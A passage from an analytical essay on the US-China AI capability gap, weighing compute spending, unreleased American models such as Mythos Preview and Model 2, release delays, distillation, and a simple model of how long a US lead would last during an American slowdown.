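Money spent on chips takes time to affect models, because companies have to build data centres, run experiments and train a model before they can release it. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than four times what Alibaba plans to spend in an average year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Much of what the American cloud companies spent in 2026 will not affect models until 2027.

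If the ratio of US to Chinese compute stays constant, the capability lag should stay constant too. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the overall compute gap between the two countries' laboratories had probably not changed much, and suggested this was why the capability gap had not changed much either. If so, forecasters who expected the capability gap to widen by 2026 were too early in expecting the compute gap to grow, but they could still be right that a larger compute gap would widen the capability gap.

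The effect of even a sharp rise in the ratio would be hard to see at first. With the conversion used above, doubling the ratio adds only four to six months to the lag, and the lag can change by that much between one Chinese flagship model and the next. One bad year for Chinese releases would therefore not prove that chips were the cause.

The American lead on GDPx and Z.ai's late flagship are some evidence that the chip lead is having a delayed effect. The possible nine-month lag that Ahmed reported is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's researchers had linked that figure to the loss of distillation, not to chips.

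The self-reinforcing lead that Amodei described could also widen the gap without any change in the ratio. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, discussed the evidence with Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. The most striking figure he had seen was that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent was doubling every month. He took this as a sign that they found the agent valuable, but not as strong evidence that AI research would soon run by itself.

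The weakness of this explanation is that anyone can use it every year. Schmidt expected better American chips to leave China struggling in 2024, Xu expected a wider gap in 2026, and Heim gave no date. Someone who now expects the effect in 2027 should say what lag would prove them wrong. Epoch AI came close in April, when it judged the gap unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It is too early to judge that forecast. A large effect in 2027 would support Xu's reasoning, though perhaps not his date, and would refute *AI 2027*'s prediction of a three-to-six-month lag through 2028.

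### Stronger models that outsiders cannot test

American companies have models that are better than the ones they sell. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only a limited release. In August it described a model called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger still, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said the improvement from Mythos to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

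OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that month over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced a broad release in September, it planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

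Unreleased models can greatly increase the score gap and the catch-up time, but they don't affect the lag until a Chinese model approaches their level. Kimi K3 was far below Mythos Preview's level, so Mythos did not change Kimi K3's lag, as scaling01 noted.

The lag between American and Chinese releases depends partly on how long companies wait to release a finished model. If American companies typically wait six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and Chinese companies wait two, the true lag between finished models is about a month longer than the lag between releases.

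The error would grow once a Chinese model matched a model that American companies had kept to themselves. Suppose that in March 2027 a Chinese company released a model as good as Model 2, before any American company had sold one that strong. The public record would show China in the lead, although Anthropic had been using a model of that quality for at least seven months.

Chinese laboratories might also hold models back, but there is much less evidence that they do. A contributor to the forum thread *the gap between US and Chinese models is < 2 months* assumed that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 at most a couple of weeks after finishing it. Z.ai's plan for GLM-5.5 also left little time between the end of training and release. Shorter safety testing may be one reason. scaling01 thinks more thorough testing could add about a month to American release times. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba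 was moving towards closed models, but customers can still use a closed model and testers can still score it. Chinese companies could still have strong models they have never mentioned.

Public releases can't settle the question because they don't reveal a company's best model or when it finished training. Employees' impressions don't help much either, since fear of a model doesn't measure its capabilities. Denain told Lambert in September that he didn't think people at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything specific, hidden from outsiders, that justified far greater alarm. Mills's sources suggested otherwise two months later.

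It would take training dates from both countries and scores from an outside body that tested unreleased models confidentially. The testers would also need new tests. Anthropic said its most concrete evaluations no longer measured improvements in its models' abilities, which made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of publicly available Chinese models. The blogger gleech suggests that these models may generalise less well to tasks they haven't seen, and cites a drop in the Chinese model Yi's score on fresh data. Yi is an old model, but the results on GDPx fit this pattern.

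Public tests also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run, which Heim points out depends on compute. Parrack reckons that the American advantage here could exceed nine to one. If the United States had nine units of compute to China's one, and an American laboratory matched the half unit China put into research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. But this is a lead in quantity, and most of the other forecasts were about the quality of models.

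Unreleased models support Tang Jie's warning about a widening gap and weaken the July 2026 claims that the American lead had gone. But they are a poor defence of a forecast about public models. Any comparison that includes unreleased models has to include those of both countries.

### The lag if American companies slowed down

All of these forecasts assume that American companies keep working at full speed. If those companies slowed down, the part of China's progress that tilmanr and Schaeffer trace to the United States would slow too. The sources they name include smuggled chips, distillation, the use of American models, training environments that Chinese laboratories buy, espionage, and researchers who return from abroad.

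A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed. If a share d of Chinese progress depends on new American progress, and slows down with it, the lead lasts

L / ((1 − s)(1 − d)) months.

With a lead of six months:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the US | Lead lasts if the US stops completely | Lead lasts if the US works at half speed |
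|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months |

At the bottom of the table, an American slowdown could last for years. But the calculation assumes that Chinese progress slows at once, which is unlikely if American companies keep selling the models they already have. A follower six months behind can keep distilling those models until it has learned what it can from them. It might close most of the gap at full speed, and lose the help of American models only when it tried to go beyond them. tilmanr and Schaeffer's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that China would take a long lead than to doubt that it would catch up.

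The result also depends on whether American companies slow their research or only their releases. mtslive, in *America First*, points out that companies can release new abilities more slowly without slowing internal progress nearly as much. Chinese laboratories would then have less to copy, and the American lead would survive inside the companies. If the companies slowed their research but kept releasing everything, the lead would shrink much faster.

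Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress depends on the United States. mtslive proposes tracking how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models. The estimates of distillation's value from DeepSeek's researchers and from Chhabra describe a possible one-time setback, after which Chinese laboratories could move as fast as before, so they do not measure this dependence.

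American progress on the Epoch index paused between June and mid-August 2026, which provided a small, unplanned test of whether Chinese progress depended on it. The Chinese flagship models released in August did not beat Kimi K3, as would be expected if Chinese progress depended heavily on American progress. However, two months is shorter than the usual interval between one laboratory's major models, so the result could easily be chance.

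Parrack gives a different reason to think that American laboratories could slow down without permanently losing their lead. He estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good models, so a laboratory that had used up its lead could move ahead again if it kept its chips. He adds that companies could use the time to protect their models from theft, which would reduce what China gains from them, but he writes that they are not currently on track to stop a state from stealing them. If China stole the best American model during the slowdown, it could close much of the gap overnight, however far behind it had been when the slowdown began.
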